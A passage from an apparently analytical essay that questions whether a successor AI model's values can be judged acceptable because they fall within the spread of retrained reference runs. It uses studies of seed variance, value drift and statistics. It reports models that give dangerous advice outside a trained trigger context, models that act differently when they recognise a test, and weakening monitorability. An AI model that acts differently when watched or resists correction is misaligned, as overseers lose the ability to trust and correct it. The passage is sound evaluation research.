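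To look for rarer results, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one was highly skilled and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If about one run in 512 is like this, a reference set of five runs has roughly a 1% chance of including such a run.

Maze agents are very simple, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their environment may be too uniform for agents to learn anything that generalises. But they clearly show that agents can perform equally well on the same test and still pursue different objects, even when the developer repeats the training procedure without error.

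### Value differences between runs of current models

One possible answer to the objection is that developers now train language models directly on how to behave. If the training data includes many examples of accepting correction, the loss does measure acceptance of correction, and equally well-trained models should accept correction to a similar degree.

The answer is partly right, as Liu, Xu and colleagues found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. Across experiments, they varied the share of Democratic answers in the data from 0 to 100%. They then measured each model's agreement score, which is the share of answers matching the Democratic majority among those that matched either party's majority.

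Liu and colleagues repeated this with three seeds for 15 combinations of model and training method. The typical standard deviation across seeds ranged from 1.2 to 7.6 percentage points. The training data had a much larger effect. In one model, the agreement score rose from 0 to 99% as the data went from all Republican to all Democratic. So when training addresses a preference directly, the developer's choice of data largely determines the result, and chance moves it by a few points. This is the most favourable case, however, because the test questions covered content that had appeared in training, though in different words.

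The amount of variation depended on the training method. For OLMo-2-7B, the standard deviation in political leaning was 1.2 points when the researchers trained the model on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. It was 7.6 points when they added a round of reinforcement learning between those two stages. Under the variability rule, the extra round would let a successor's political leaning shift about six times as far, because training would control that leaning less well and not because anyone had decided that larger shifts were acceptable.

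An agreement score is also a poor measure of how firmly a model holds a preference. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had similar political leanings but different training histories, and tried to push each one towards the other party's answers. They measured the flip rate, the share of answers favouring the model's preferred party that changed to favour the other party. All of the models in the table leaned Democratic after two stages of training.

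| Leaning after the first stage | Flip rate when a prompt orders the model to switch sides | Flip rate when researchers weaken the last stage of training |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

The high figure in the bottom right is not very surprising, because weakening the last stage brings back some of what the first stage taught. But it means a model can lean Democratic on every test of its answers and still be close to leaning Republican. These differences come from the order of training, not from seeds, so reruns of one recipe would not show them. A successor with a different training history could match the reference runs' scores even though its lean is far easier to reverse.

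In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues tested a kind of succession by training smaller student models on answers from teacher models with opposite leanings. The training data covered ordinary questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and contained no opinion questions, but the students still picked up some of their teachers' leanings. The teachers' agreement scores were about 63 points apart, and the students' average scores were between 1.5 and 5.6 points apart, depending on the student model. The gap between students is about the size of the variation between seeds in the larger models. If the students vary by a similar amount between seeds, a developer who compared one student with a set of reruns would usually find nothing unusual, even though the teacher had shifted the student's leanings in a particular direction.

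Liu and colleagues tested the models on much the same questions that they had trained them on. The results of a single recipe can diverge much further when training and testing contexts differ, as O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They were trying to confine bad behaviour to the context where it was trained. They used synthetic documents to teach a language model with 120 billion weights that AI systems may misbehave in a special context, identified by an invented word. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving dangerous advice when its instructions placed it in that context. Finally, they tested the model without the invented word.

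Whether misbehaviour spread outside the special context depended partly on the seed. With the broadest collection of documents, misbehaviour outside that context stayed close to the minimum in every run. With each narrower collection, and with a rival method that relied on a prompt alone, it spread in at least one run. The researchers stopped training after a fixed number of steps, and the runs began to misbehave at very different times, so some runs that looked safe might have misbehaved with more training.

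In another version of the experiment, the reward also covered following detailed formatting instructions. This skill improved steadily in all the runs. O'Brien and colleagues remark that an average describes it well, whereas an average of the misalignment scores combines outcomes that differ in kind. A developer who chose runs for a reference set because they followed instructions equally well would have included both models that misbehaved only in the special context and models that also misbehaved outside it. The reward applied only inside that context, so the runs could diverge outside it without losing reward.

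Chance can also hide the effect of a deliberate change in training. In *Why2Speak* (2026), Mendi and Bent trained a language model to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. One version of the training rewarded only correct decisions. The other added a bonus when the model's decision depended on its written reasoning, which would make the reasoning more useful to a person checking it.

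To measure how much the model's decisions depended on its reasoning, they counted how many decisions changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway and when they replaced all of it with neutral filler. If filler changes more decisions than the cut does, the content of the reasoning matters. Before any reinforcement learning, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and the cut changed 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 points. After training with the plain reward, three seeds gave gaps of 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. With the bonus, the gaps were 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points.

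The averages under the two rewards differ by less than 6 points, while the three runs with the plain reward span 18 points. Someone comparing one run of each could have concluded that the bonus helped, did nothing or did harm, depending on the seeds. Mendi and Bent therefore argue that researchers should compare several runs of each reward instead of testing one run on many examples. Dependence on reasoning matters for oversight, though it is not a value. Here a developer could change the reward and still produce a model well within the range of the plain-reward runs.

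### Which random choices the seeds change

"Changing the seed" means different things in these experiments because they repeated different parts of training. Most language models first go through a long pretraining stage, in which they learn to predict text, and then through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Repeating only the last stage does not measure any variation that chance introduced earlier.

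| Study | What the seeds changed | What the runs had in common |
|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues, on BERT | Pretraining, fine-tuning or both | Training data and recipe |
| McCoy and colleagues | Data order and the starting weights of one new layer in fine-tuning | A single pretrained model |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | All the starting weights and the mazes used in training | Recipe and reward |
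| Liu and colleagues | Data order, the starting values of some added weights, and the answers sampled in reinforcement learning | The same pretrained model and training examples |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Everything before reinforcement learning |
| Mendi and Bent | Reinforcement learning | The model before reinforcement learning |

D'Amour and colleagues found that, in the pronoun task, models from the same pretraining run clustered together, and some clusters relied on gender much more than others. If they had fine-tuned only one pretrained model 20 times, they would have seen one cluster and underestimated how much models vary when pretraining is repeated too.

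Because pretraining is so expensive to repeat, a developer of large models is likely to build its reference set by rerunning only fine-tuning. That set would be too narrow for a successor with a new pretraining run, and the developer might reject the successor for differences that a rerun of the full recipe would also have produced. But if the successor is only a further fine-tuning of the predecessor, a reference set with several pretraining runs would make changes much larger than fine-tuning normally causes look acceptable. For a fair comparison, the reference runs should repeat the stages in which the successor differs from the predecessor and share the rest.

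Reinforcement learning adds a source of chance that ordinary fine-tuning lacks, because the model learns from its own randomly sampled answers. If an early answer happens to earn a reward, it becomes more likely, which affects what the model tries next. Liu and colleagues suggest this is one reason why two of their three models varied more after reinforcement learning than after training on example answers alone. The third model varied less. In the two models that varied more, adding a stage of training on pairs of answers before reinforcement learning reduced the standard deviation from 6.4 points to 3.3 in one and 3.7 in the other.

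Some of the measured variation also comes from the test itself, because any finite test happens to suit some runs better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. After correcting for the effect of the finite test, the paper estimates the lasting differences between runs at 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

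So most of the apparent variation in the smaller model came from the choice of test questions, and almost none of it would have mattered to users. A developer that measured values with a short test would get too wide a range for the same reason, and the rule would become more permissive as the test got worse. The larger model really did vary, about ten times as much as the smaller one. This qualifies the finding by Fehlauer and colleagues that larger models' next-word predictions converge faster, because larger models may agree more after pretraining and still respond less predictably to fine-tuning.

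### Adding value tests to the entry conditions

Instead of relying on loss alone, a developer could admit a run to the reference set only if its loss is low enough and it passes a series of value tests, such as accepting correction in at least 85% of cases. This would support the premise the rule depends on, that every model in the set would have been acceptable to deploy.

All five runs in the invented example meet the requirement, and so does any successor inside their range. On this trait, then, checking the range can never catch a bad successor that the requirement would miss. It can only reject some successors that meet the requirement, such as one at 85.5%. The developer could skip the reference runs and test the successor directly against the requirement, which would cost far less.

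The defender's best reply is that the tests and the spread can cover different traits. The value tests would ensure that the reference runs are decent models, and the spread would show how much decent models vary in everything else. This works only if passing the tests predicts a model's other traits. But when D'Amour and colleagues gave 100 fine-tuned versions of BERT a dozen stress tests, a model's results on one test were usually a poor guide to its results on another, unless the two tests checked for the same weakness. With a correlation of 0.2, for example, one result explains only about 4% of the variance in the other.

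The maze agents show how this goes wrong. Suppose a developer wanted agents that follow colour and, as an entry test, offered them a yellow gem and a red line. Most of the agents would pass, and the reference set would look uniform, but the same agents choose differently from one another when the line is green. To reveal this difference, the developer would have had to guess that agents might detect yellow objects using only the red or only the green channel of the image, and few people would think of that before seeing the results.

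Small changes in a test's wording can matter as much as the choice of trait. In one part of their study, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky advice instead of using reinforcement learning. One of these models gave risky advice in 21% of cases when told that it was an AI assistant, and in 51% when told that it was an AI assistant in quarantine mode. Before the fine-tuning, it gave none with either prompt. An entry test with the first wording would have given a much more favourable picture of this model than one with the second.

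The reference runs are still useful for deciding what to investigate. If a successor passes every value test but falls far outside the runs on some measure for which nobody has set a requirement, it has probably changed in a way that retraining does not explain, and the developer should find out why before releasing it. Watson-Daniels and colleagues use disagreement among models similarly, as a guide to where to look. Using the runs this way does not give the developer a reason to accept a successor that falls inside their range.

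A developer must set the requirements independently of the reference runs. If it sets the minimum at 85% because its worst run scored 86%, every reference run will pass the entry test, whatever the recipe produced. The developer needs to justify the 85% separately, based on the harm that the model could do in the other 15% of cases.

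## Testing whether a successor falls inside the spread

A successor at 87% falls within the range of the five reference runs, which scored from 86% to 95%. But each of these scores contains some noise from the test, and five runs give only a rough idea of what the recipe produces. Depending on how the developer allows for these two uncertainties, the lowest passing score can be anywhere from 66% to 86%.

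### Choosing what to measure

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the most careful recent method for detecting a shift in a model's values. To measure acceptance of oversight, Kaplan wrote 30 questions about being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. A second AI model, the judge, sorted the replies into acceptance, conditional acceptance and refusal, and Kaplan counted only full acceptance as aligned. Kaplan tested two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly.

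A preliminary run showed why each trait needs its own score. Kaplan had fine-tuned Qwen on subtly harmful medical advice. The share of aligned answers across all seven traits fell by 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise. But the score for self-interest, which measures whether a model turns down resources and access that its task doesn't require, fell by about 18 points. The score for acceptance of oversight fell by about 16, though that result was borderline. Traits chosen for their large changes tend to look more changed than they are, so Kaplan wrote new questions for these two. On the new questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points.

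The questions also have to leave room for scores to rise or fall. If a model already gives the aligned answer 97% of the time, the test can barely detect an improvement. Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, so a short questionnaire can't measure the spread of a behaviour that occurs once in 200 conversations.

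The test settings matter as much as the questions. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that were harmful, and compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers. The table shows the change in the self-interest score, in percentage points, for the same copies with written reasoning on and off.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
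|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The copy trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct answers with reasoning on, but 30 points worse with reasoning off. In a separate experiment, a few sentences of reasoning (up to 256 tokens, or word fragments) hid most of the shift, reducing this copy's fall from 21 points to 5.

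When Kaplan had the judge score the reasoning as well, less than 2% of replies combined bad reasoning with a good answer, so the copies do not seem to have been hiding harmful intentions behind harmless answers. One explanation Kaplan offers is that the harmful examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning may let the original safety training take effect again.

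A successor could match every reference run with reasoning on but fall far outside their range with it off. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a developer needs to measure a separate spread for each reasoning setting people will use.

### Noise from the test and noise from training

A model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. To find out how much this matters, Kaplan ran a null test, comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any gap is noise. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

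The judge contributed little of this noise. It gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies, and it accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons. Most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness, so adding questions would reduce the noise more than improving the judge. The judge's consistent mistakes cancel out because it makes them on both models, unless the successor phrases its refusals in a new way that the judge misreads.

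Kaplan's training mixtures provide known doses for checking the test, much as a laboratory checks a scale with standard weights. Kaplan also gives the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, but between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. Halving these figures takes four times as many questions. In the less sensitive settings, the test would often miss a five-point fall like the one in the invented example.

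The null test doesn't measure variation between training runs, because it resamples one finished model. Kaplan checked that variation with three pairs of fine-tunes that differed only in their seeds. The scores in each pair differed by no more than the test's uncertainty. At the 75% dose, for example, Qwen's self-interest score fell by 1.2 points with one seed and 2.3 with the other. That is reassuring, but two runs give very little information about a spread, and the runs in each pair shared the same pretraining.

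Kaplan also estimated traits directly from the models' internal activity, where the seed mattered much more. Changing the test prompts moved these estimates by 1 to 3%, while changing the seed moved some of them by about 20% of the full effect of the harmful training. An error bar that reflected only the choice of prompts would have been far too narrow.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a similar gap in accuracy. With 1,000 test questions, the usual margin of error on their Greek benchmark was about 3.4 points either way, while retraining with new seeds moved the score by up to 7.7 points. They call this retraining variation the noise floor. Their three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but with only three runs, the 95% interval for that figure is 2.3 to 27.7.

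A longer test reduces only one kind of noise. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, make this explicit for medical imaging, where researchers often claim that one method beats another by a point or so. They write the uncertainty in the difference between methods A and B as

SE² = SE²(test) + δ²(A) + δ²(B)

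SE(test) is the uncertainty due to the limited number of test cases, and it shrinks as the test grows. Each δ (delta) is a method's standard deviation across seeds, which more testing doesn't reduce. If both δs are one point, the formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points even with unlimited test cases, and a method that leads by one point has about a 24% chance of being no better than its rival.

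A developer can use the same arithmetic in reverse to estimate how much the reference runs really differ. Suppose that each run in the invented example faced 100 interruptions once, and that every interruption had about a 9% chance of being resisted. Chance in the answers alone would then give the scores a standard deviation of 2.9 points, compared with the observed 3.4. Subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation of about √(3.4² − 2.9²), or 1.8 points, for the real differences between runs. A successor whose true rate is 87% would therefore be about two standard deviations below the average run, rather than the one calculated from the observed spread.

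With only five runs, that subtraction is very rough. A better remedy is to test each model on 1,000 interruptions, which reduces the noise in the answers to 0.9 points. All the models should also run on the same equipment, because Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers.

Asking each model the same questions repeatedly can also show whether a successor resists correction in the same situations as its predecessor. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) borrowed a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. Cacioli asked successive versions of a model 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. For each question, the method divides the change in the share of correct answers by the standard error of that change, and counts the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

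Llama 3.1's overall accuracy was 1.6 points higher than Llama 3's. Cacioli excluded the questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the 952 questions left, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%. Asking each question only once, with randomness turned off, missed 42% of these reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise.

Cacioli did not retrain any models, so these figures don't show how many questions would change reliably between two runs of the same training recipe with different seeds. A developer applying the variability rule to individual situations would also need that number, which would come from comparing pairs of reference runs.

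### What five runs can establish

Even with perfectly precise scores, the simplest version of the rule often rejects a successor trained with an unchanged recipe. If one of six runs of the same recipe is called the successor, it has a one-in-six chance of having the highest score and the same chance of having the lowest, so it falls outside the range of the other five a third of the time. With k reference runs, the chance is 2/(k + 1). Reducing that to 5% takes 39 reference runs, or 19 if the developer is concerned only about a lower score.

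The range of scores also widens with more runs. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the range averages about 8 points for five runs and about 14 for 39 runs.

The usual way to make do with few runs is to assume the bell curve and calculate a prediction interval, which should contain the next run 95% of the time:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The mean is 90.6, the standard deviation s is 3.4, and k is 5. For five runs, the multiplier t is 2.78. It would be 1.96 if the developer knew the standard deviation exactly, but five runs are compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from about 2.0 to 9.7 points. The interval runs from about 80 to 101%. The impossible upper end shows that a bell curve fits poorly near 100%. The lower end is more worrying, because a successor at 81% would pass despite being five points below the worst reference run and eleven below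 the predecessor.

Such a pass mainly reflects how little five runs can rule out. If a new process lowered average acceptance of correction by ten points, to 80.6%, and left the scatter unchanged at 3.4 points, about half of its models would still pass.

A 95% prediction interval contains a new run's result 95% of the time, on average over many reference sets. A developer that judges a whole line of successors against one set needs a stronger guarantee, since an unlucky set would distort every decision. To be 95% confident that the observed range covers at least 95% of all the runs the recipe could give, the developer needs 93 runs. With five runs, and assuming the results follow a bell curve, the same guarantee requires limits about 17 points either side of the mean.

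Assuming that the scores follow a bell curve is risky, because Kirouane and Petrocheilos think their one low-scoring run looks more like an occasional failure than part of an even scatter. If they are right, a standard deviation describes neither the good runs nor the bad ones.

*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution. Each model gets a number for every test case, such as its probability of complying with an interruption, and a curve shows the share of cases at or below each value. Averaging these curves over many training runs gives a reference curve. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the reference curve and the candidate's curve.

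With 1,000 test cases for each curve, a gap of about 6 percentage points is enough to reject the candidate at the 5% level. With 100,000, a gap of only 0.6 points is enough, and the test would reject most ordinary reruns because hardly any run is exactly average. So Banerjee and colleagues calculate the smallest share of test cases one would have to discount for the candidate to match the reference curve. A developer could calculate that share for every reference run and check whether the successor's is unusually large. But the curves don't show which cases got which values, so a successor that resists correction in entirely new situations could have the same curve as its predecessor.

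### Why developers cannot simply train more

Kirouane and Petrocheilos worked out how many runs they would have needed. To detect a difference Δ between two recipes 90% of the time, when runs have a standard deviation of σ, the number for each recipe is about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

The researchers would have needed 11 runs of each recipe to detect the largest effect they had measured, 6.3 points, and 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. They lacked the resources for either, although each run only fine-tuned an existing model and fit on a single machine with eight graphics processors. By the same formula, a developer would need about ten runs each of the old and new processes to detect a five-point fall in average acceptance of correction.

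Pretraining a frontier model takes up much of a developer's computing power for weeks or months. Thirty-nine repeats would take up that computing power for years and produce models that nobody intended to release, and the predecessor would be obsolete well before the last run finished. The developer therefore has to look for a substitute for repeating the pretraining.

It could repeat the whole recipe on small models, but nobody knows how to estimate a large model's spread from theirs. The BERT and next-word results described earlier conflict on whether larger models vary more. A small model may also be unable to do the work in which the trait appears. For example, if it can't do a long programming task, nobody can find out how it reacts to being interrupted halfway through one.

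The other option is to repeat only fine-tuning, the last stage of training, on the full-sized model, which leaves out the variation from pretraining. Suppose pretraining and fine-tuning independently vary a trait with standard deviations of 4 and 3 points. Repeating all of training would give a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²), or 5 points, but repeating only fine-tuning would give 3.

If the developer has measured this narrower spread well, a successor that falls inside it also falls inside the full spread. If the successor falls outside it, the developer would need at least a few complete training runs to distinguish an effect of the new process from ordinary variation in pretraining.

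### Judging many traits together

Values include many traits, and testing each one separately causes two opposite problems. The first is false alarms. If a developer measures 20 independent traits and uses a 95% interval for each, an ordinary rerun of the old recipe passes all 20 tests only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

The standard correction is to widen the intervals until an ordinary rerun passes all 20 tests 95% of the time, which means using a 99.7% interval for each trait. If the developer knew the standard deviations exactly, this would widen each interval by about half. Estimating them from five runs widens the intervals much more. The interval for accepting correction would extend down to 66%, so the test could reject almost nothing the developer was likely to build.

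Second, testing each trait separately ignores correlations between traits. Suppose the developer measures acceptance of correction in programming tasks and in office tasks, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 across the reference runs. The successor is 1.5 standard deviations above average in programming and 1.5 below in office work. It passes both tests, since each allows 1.96, even though a reference run that is high on one measure is rarely low on the other.

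But the two scores almost never differ this much in the reference runs. With a correlation of 0.9, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or about 0.45, when each score is in units of its own standard deviation. The successor's gap is 3, which is 6.7 times that standard deviation. The general form of this calculation is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a cloud, allowing for the cloud's shape. Here it is also 6.7. For two traits, 95% of ordinary runs lie within a distance of 2.45. Having only five reference runs raises the limit to about 5.5, but the successor would still fail.

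A joint test can also be more lenient. A successor 2.1 standard deviations above average on both traits would fail each separate test but pass the joint one. Its Mahalanobis distance is only about 2.2, because the runs often differ in that direction.

Five runs are too few to test 20 traits jointly. The developer would have to estimate 20 standard deviations and 190 correlations, and the test can't be calculated unless there are more runs than traits. Five runs vary in at most four independent directions, so even a tiny change in any other direction would look infinitely unusual. The developer can choose two or three traits in advance and test those jointly, or test all 20 by assuming a simple pattern of correlations, but then the result depends on the assumption as much as on the runs.

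### Models that recognise the test

All these calculations assume that the successor behaves in the test as it would in use. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. The more test-like questions showed neither more nor less drift than the others, and models rarely changed their answers in the condition where they most often mentioned being tested. But Kaplan studied changes that no model was trying to hide, and warns that a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can defeat any test of this kind.

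Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. The gap between testing and use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

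The variability rule can mislead if a successor reacts to a test differently from the models it is compared with. A judge's consistent mistakes cancel because they affect both models alike, but the effects of recognising a test may not. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a small experiment using one task that tempts a model to take an improper shortcut. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7% in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

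The two models are 23 points apart without the line and 46 points apart with it, so a developer measuring the change in values between these two versions would have got a result twice as large by adding one sentence to the prompt. The post calls its results very tentative, and one task cannot show how either model behaves in general.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that awareness of being tested increasingly affects what its models do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, investigators using readings of the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or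 by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the successor's score for the effect of awareness.

A developer might instead release the successor cautiously and watch what it does, but doing so is also getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let other systems catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

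Watching the successor in use would not supply the comparison the rule requires. Of the five reference runs, only the predecessor was deployed, so there is no spread of real-world behaviour to compare the successor with.

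## How large a difference to tolerate

Even with exact scores for every run, a developer would have to choose how large a difference to accept. One objection to the variability rule is that this choice is arbitrary, and that another equally reasonable choice would often give the opposite verdict.

### Two cut-offs, either of which can reverse the verdict

The rule needs a loss margin to determine which runs count as equally well trained, and a limit on how far a successor may be from those runs. Ganesh and colleagues use the same pair of thresholds in their general definition of multiplicity. Two models exhibit it if their performance differs by no more than one threshold while some other trait differs by more than a second.

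In the invented example, suppose the run at 95% has the lowest loss, 2.00, the runs at 92, 91 and 89% have losses of up to 2.03, and the run at 86% has a loss of 2.06. The run at 86% is then outside a loss margin of 0.05 but within a margin of 0.10. For each margin and three ways of limiting the spread, the table shows which scores would pass and what happens to the successor at 87%.

| Loss margin | Between the lowest and highest run | Within one standard deviation of the mean | Within two standard deviations |
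|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (four runs) | 89 to 95: fails | 89.3 to 94.3: fails | 86.8 to 96.8: passes |
| 0.10 (five runs) | 86 to 95: passes | 87.2 to 94.0: fails | 83.9 to 97.3: passes |

The same successor passes in three of the six cases, so a developer can find a respectable pair of cut-offs to support either releasing or rejecting it.

Research on multiplicity does not settle either number. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) says that the right loss margin depends on the application. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) suggests a margin that reflects the uncertainty in the baseline model's performance, which is sensible if the aim is to find the most accurate model. It says that how far two risk estimates must differ to count as conflicting also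 depends on the application, and might be 5 points in one field and 30 in another. In its example, two models with almost the same loss put one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%, a gap of 30.7 points that counts as a conflict if the threshold is 30 points but not if it is 35.

Some researchers avoid choosing a single margin by reporting results for many. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained 100 networks in each setting and tried ten margins, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. Marx and colleagues likewise recommend plotting disagreement against the margin, because a small change in the margin can have a large effect. This works well in a research paper, but a developer must eventually decide whether to release the successor.

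The experiments by Apicella and colleagues also show that the same margin can be lax for one task and strict for another. Accuracy at recognising clothes in images varied so little that nearly all 100 networks qualified even with a small margin. Accuracy at recognising spoken letters varied several times as much, and the number that qualified grew slowly as the margin widened. The number of networks that qualify is also a poor guide to how much they will disagree. Networks that differed only in their starting weights often qualified in smaller numbers than networks that differed only in the order of their data, yet they disagreed more about individual cases.

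The full Rashomon set can grow very fast as the margin widens. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives its size for N people as B to the power N, where B rises from 1 to 2 with the margin. With 100 people, raising B from 1.1 to 1.2 increases the size from about 14,000 to about 83 million. Ordinary training would reach very few of these models, but a developer who widens the margin admits many more possible models than the change in loss suggests.

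### Noisier training earns a wider tolerance

Agreeing on both cut-offs in advance would leave a more serious problem, because a developer with less consistent training could accept a larger change. Suppose two developers have runs that accept correction in 90.6% of cases on average, and both accept any successor within two standard deviations of that mean. One controls its training well, and its runs have a standard deviation of 1 point. The other is careless, and its runs have a standard deviation of 6 points. A successor that accepts correction in 80% of cases would fail at the careful developer, where the lowest passing score is 88.6%, but pass at the careless one, where it is 78.6%.

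Experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that an extra round of reinforcement learning can widen the tolerance in this way. Weaker models and messier data can also widen it. Marx and colleagues advise using the best baseline available because disagreement can rise with the baseline's error rate. According to Parikh, Semenova and colleagues attribute larger Rashomon sets partly to noise in the outcomes that models learn to predict.

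The variability rule therefore rewards poor control of training. A developer who makes every run accept correction at nearly the same rate will find it harder to approve its next successor than one who lets quality slip. A defender could cap the tolerance, so that a successor that accepts correction 80% of the time is unacceptable however much the runs vary. That would work, but the developer would have to justify the cap by something other than the spread between runs.

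### What makes a cut-off arbitrary

The natural reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that every test needs a cut-off, and a cut-off can be reasonable without being exact. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, defend thresholds for statistical significance this way. Nobody can justify a threshold of 0.05 over 0.0501, just as nobody can identify the grain of sand that turns a few grains into a heap. But heaps still exist, and scientists can still have good reasons for putting the threshold near 0.05.

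A developer may have good reasons for requiring a model to accept correction about 85% of the time rather than 60%, but it cannot show that 85% is enough and 84.9% is not. The variability rule is no more inexact than other tests. Its weakness is that variation between runs depends on factors such as starting weights and data order, which have no bearing on how much harm a model does when it resists correction.

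Uygun Tunç and Tunç also describe a dart player who hits the bullseye six times out of ten and then declares that six hits make a sharpshooter. Setting the standard before the first throw prevents this kind of cheating. A developer should likewise set its cut-offs before it tests the successor, although cut-offs set in advance can still be bad ones.

Many official cut-offs have no deeper basis than the ones they replaced. A draft international guideline on comparing how tablets dissolve requires a more cautious calculation when the standard deviation exceeds 8%. In a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presentation, *Navigating the Draft ICH M13B Additional Strengths Biowaiver Guideline*, Zhang, Tampal and Raines (2025) admit that both the new kind of limit and the old are arbitrary. One argument for 8% was that, in 105 data sets, it triggered the cautious calculation about as often as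 the old limits had.

A cut-off learned from data also depends on judgement. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) monitors a model as it repeatedly revises its own answers, and stops it if an index of drift exceeds a threshold. The researchers present their thresholds as learned from data and so not arbitrary. But the threshold of 0.44 depends on what experts considered substantial drift when they labelled a small set of answers. The researchers then chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which penalises missed drift and false alarms equally. That weighting is doubtful if a missed change in values can do far more damage than an unnecessary investigation.

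### Showing closeness instead of failing to find a difference

Drug regulators use equivalence testing to decide whether two products are similar enough. In an ordinary significance test, researchers start by assuming that there is no difference and reject that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong. In an equivalence test, they choose a margin in advance and start by assuming that the difference is at least that large. The products count as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference of that size or larger.

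Suppose the predecessor and the successor each face 100 interruptions, and the predecessor accepts correction in 92 of them and the successor in 87. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 3, so an ordinary test would show no significant change. Suppose also that the developer had chosen an equivalence margin of six points. Equivalence tests conventionally use a 90% interval, which here runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 2. This interval extends beyond the margin, so the developer has not shown that the models are equivalent.

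If the developer tests each model on 10,000 interruptions and gets the same rates, the 90% interval narrows to a fall of between 4.3 and 5.7 points. An ordinary test now finds a clear difference, and an equivalence test now shows that the models are equivalent to within six points. With a margin of three points, the same data would show that the models are not equivalent.

A short and noisy trial makes a real fall harder to detect, so it helps the successor pass an ordinary test. The same trial makes an equivalence test harder to pass, which gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly. A developer worried only about a fall can check the lower limit alone.

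The variability rule has the same weakness as an ordinary test when there are few reference runs. A defender of the rule could turn it into an equivalence test by basing the margin on the variation between runs and requiring the developer to show that the successor falls within it. Regulators already do something very similar with certain drugs.

### The precedent from generic drugs

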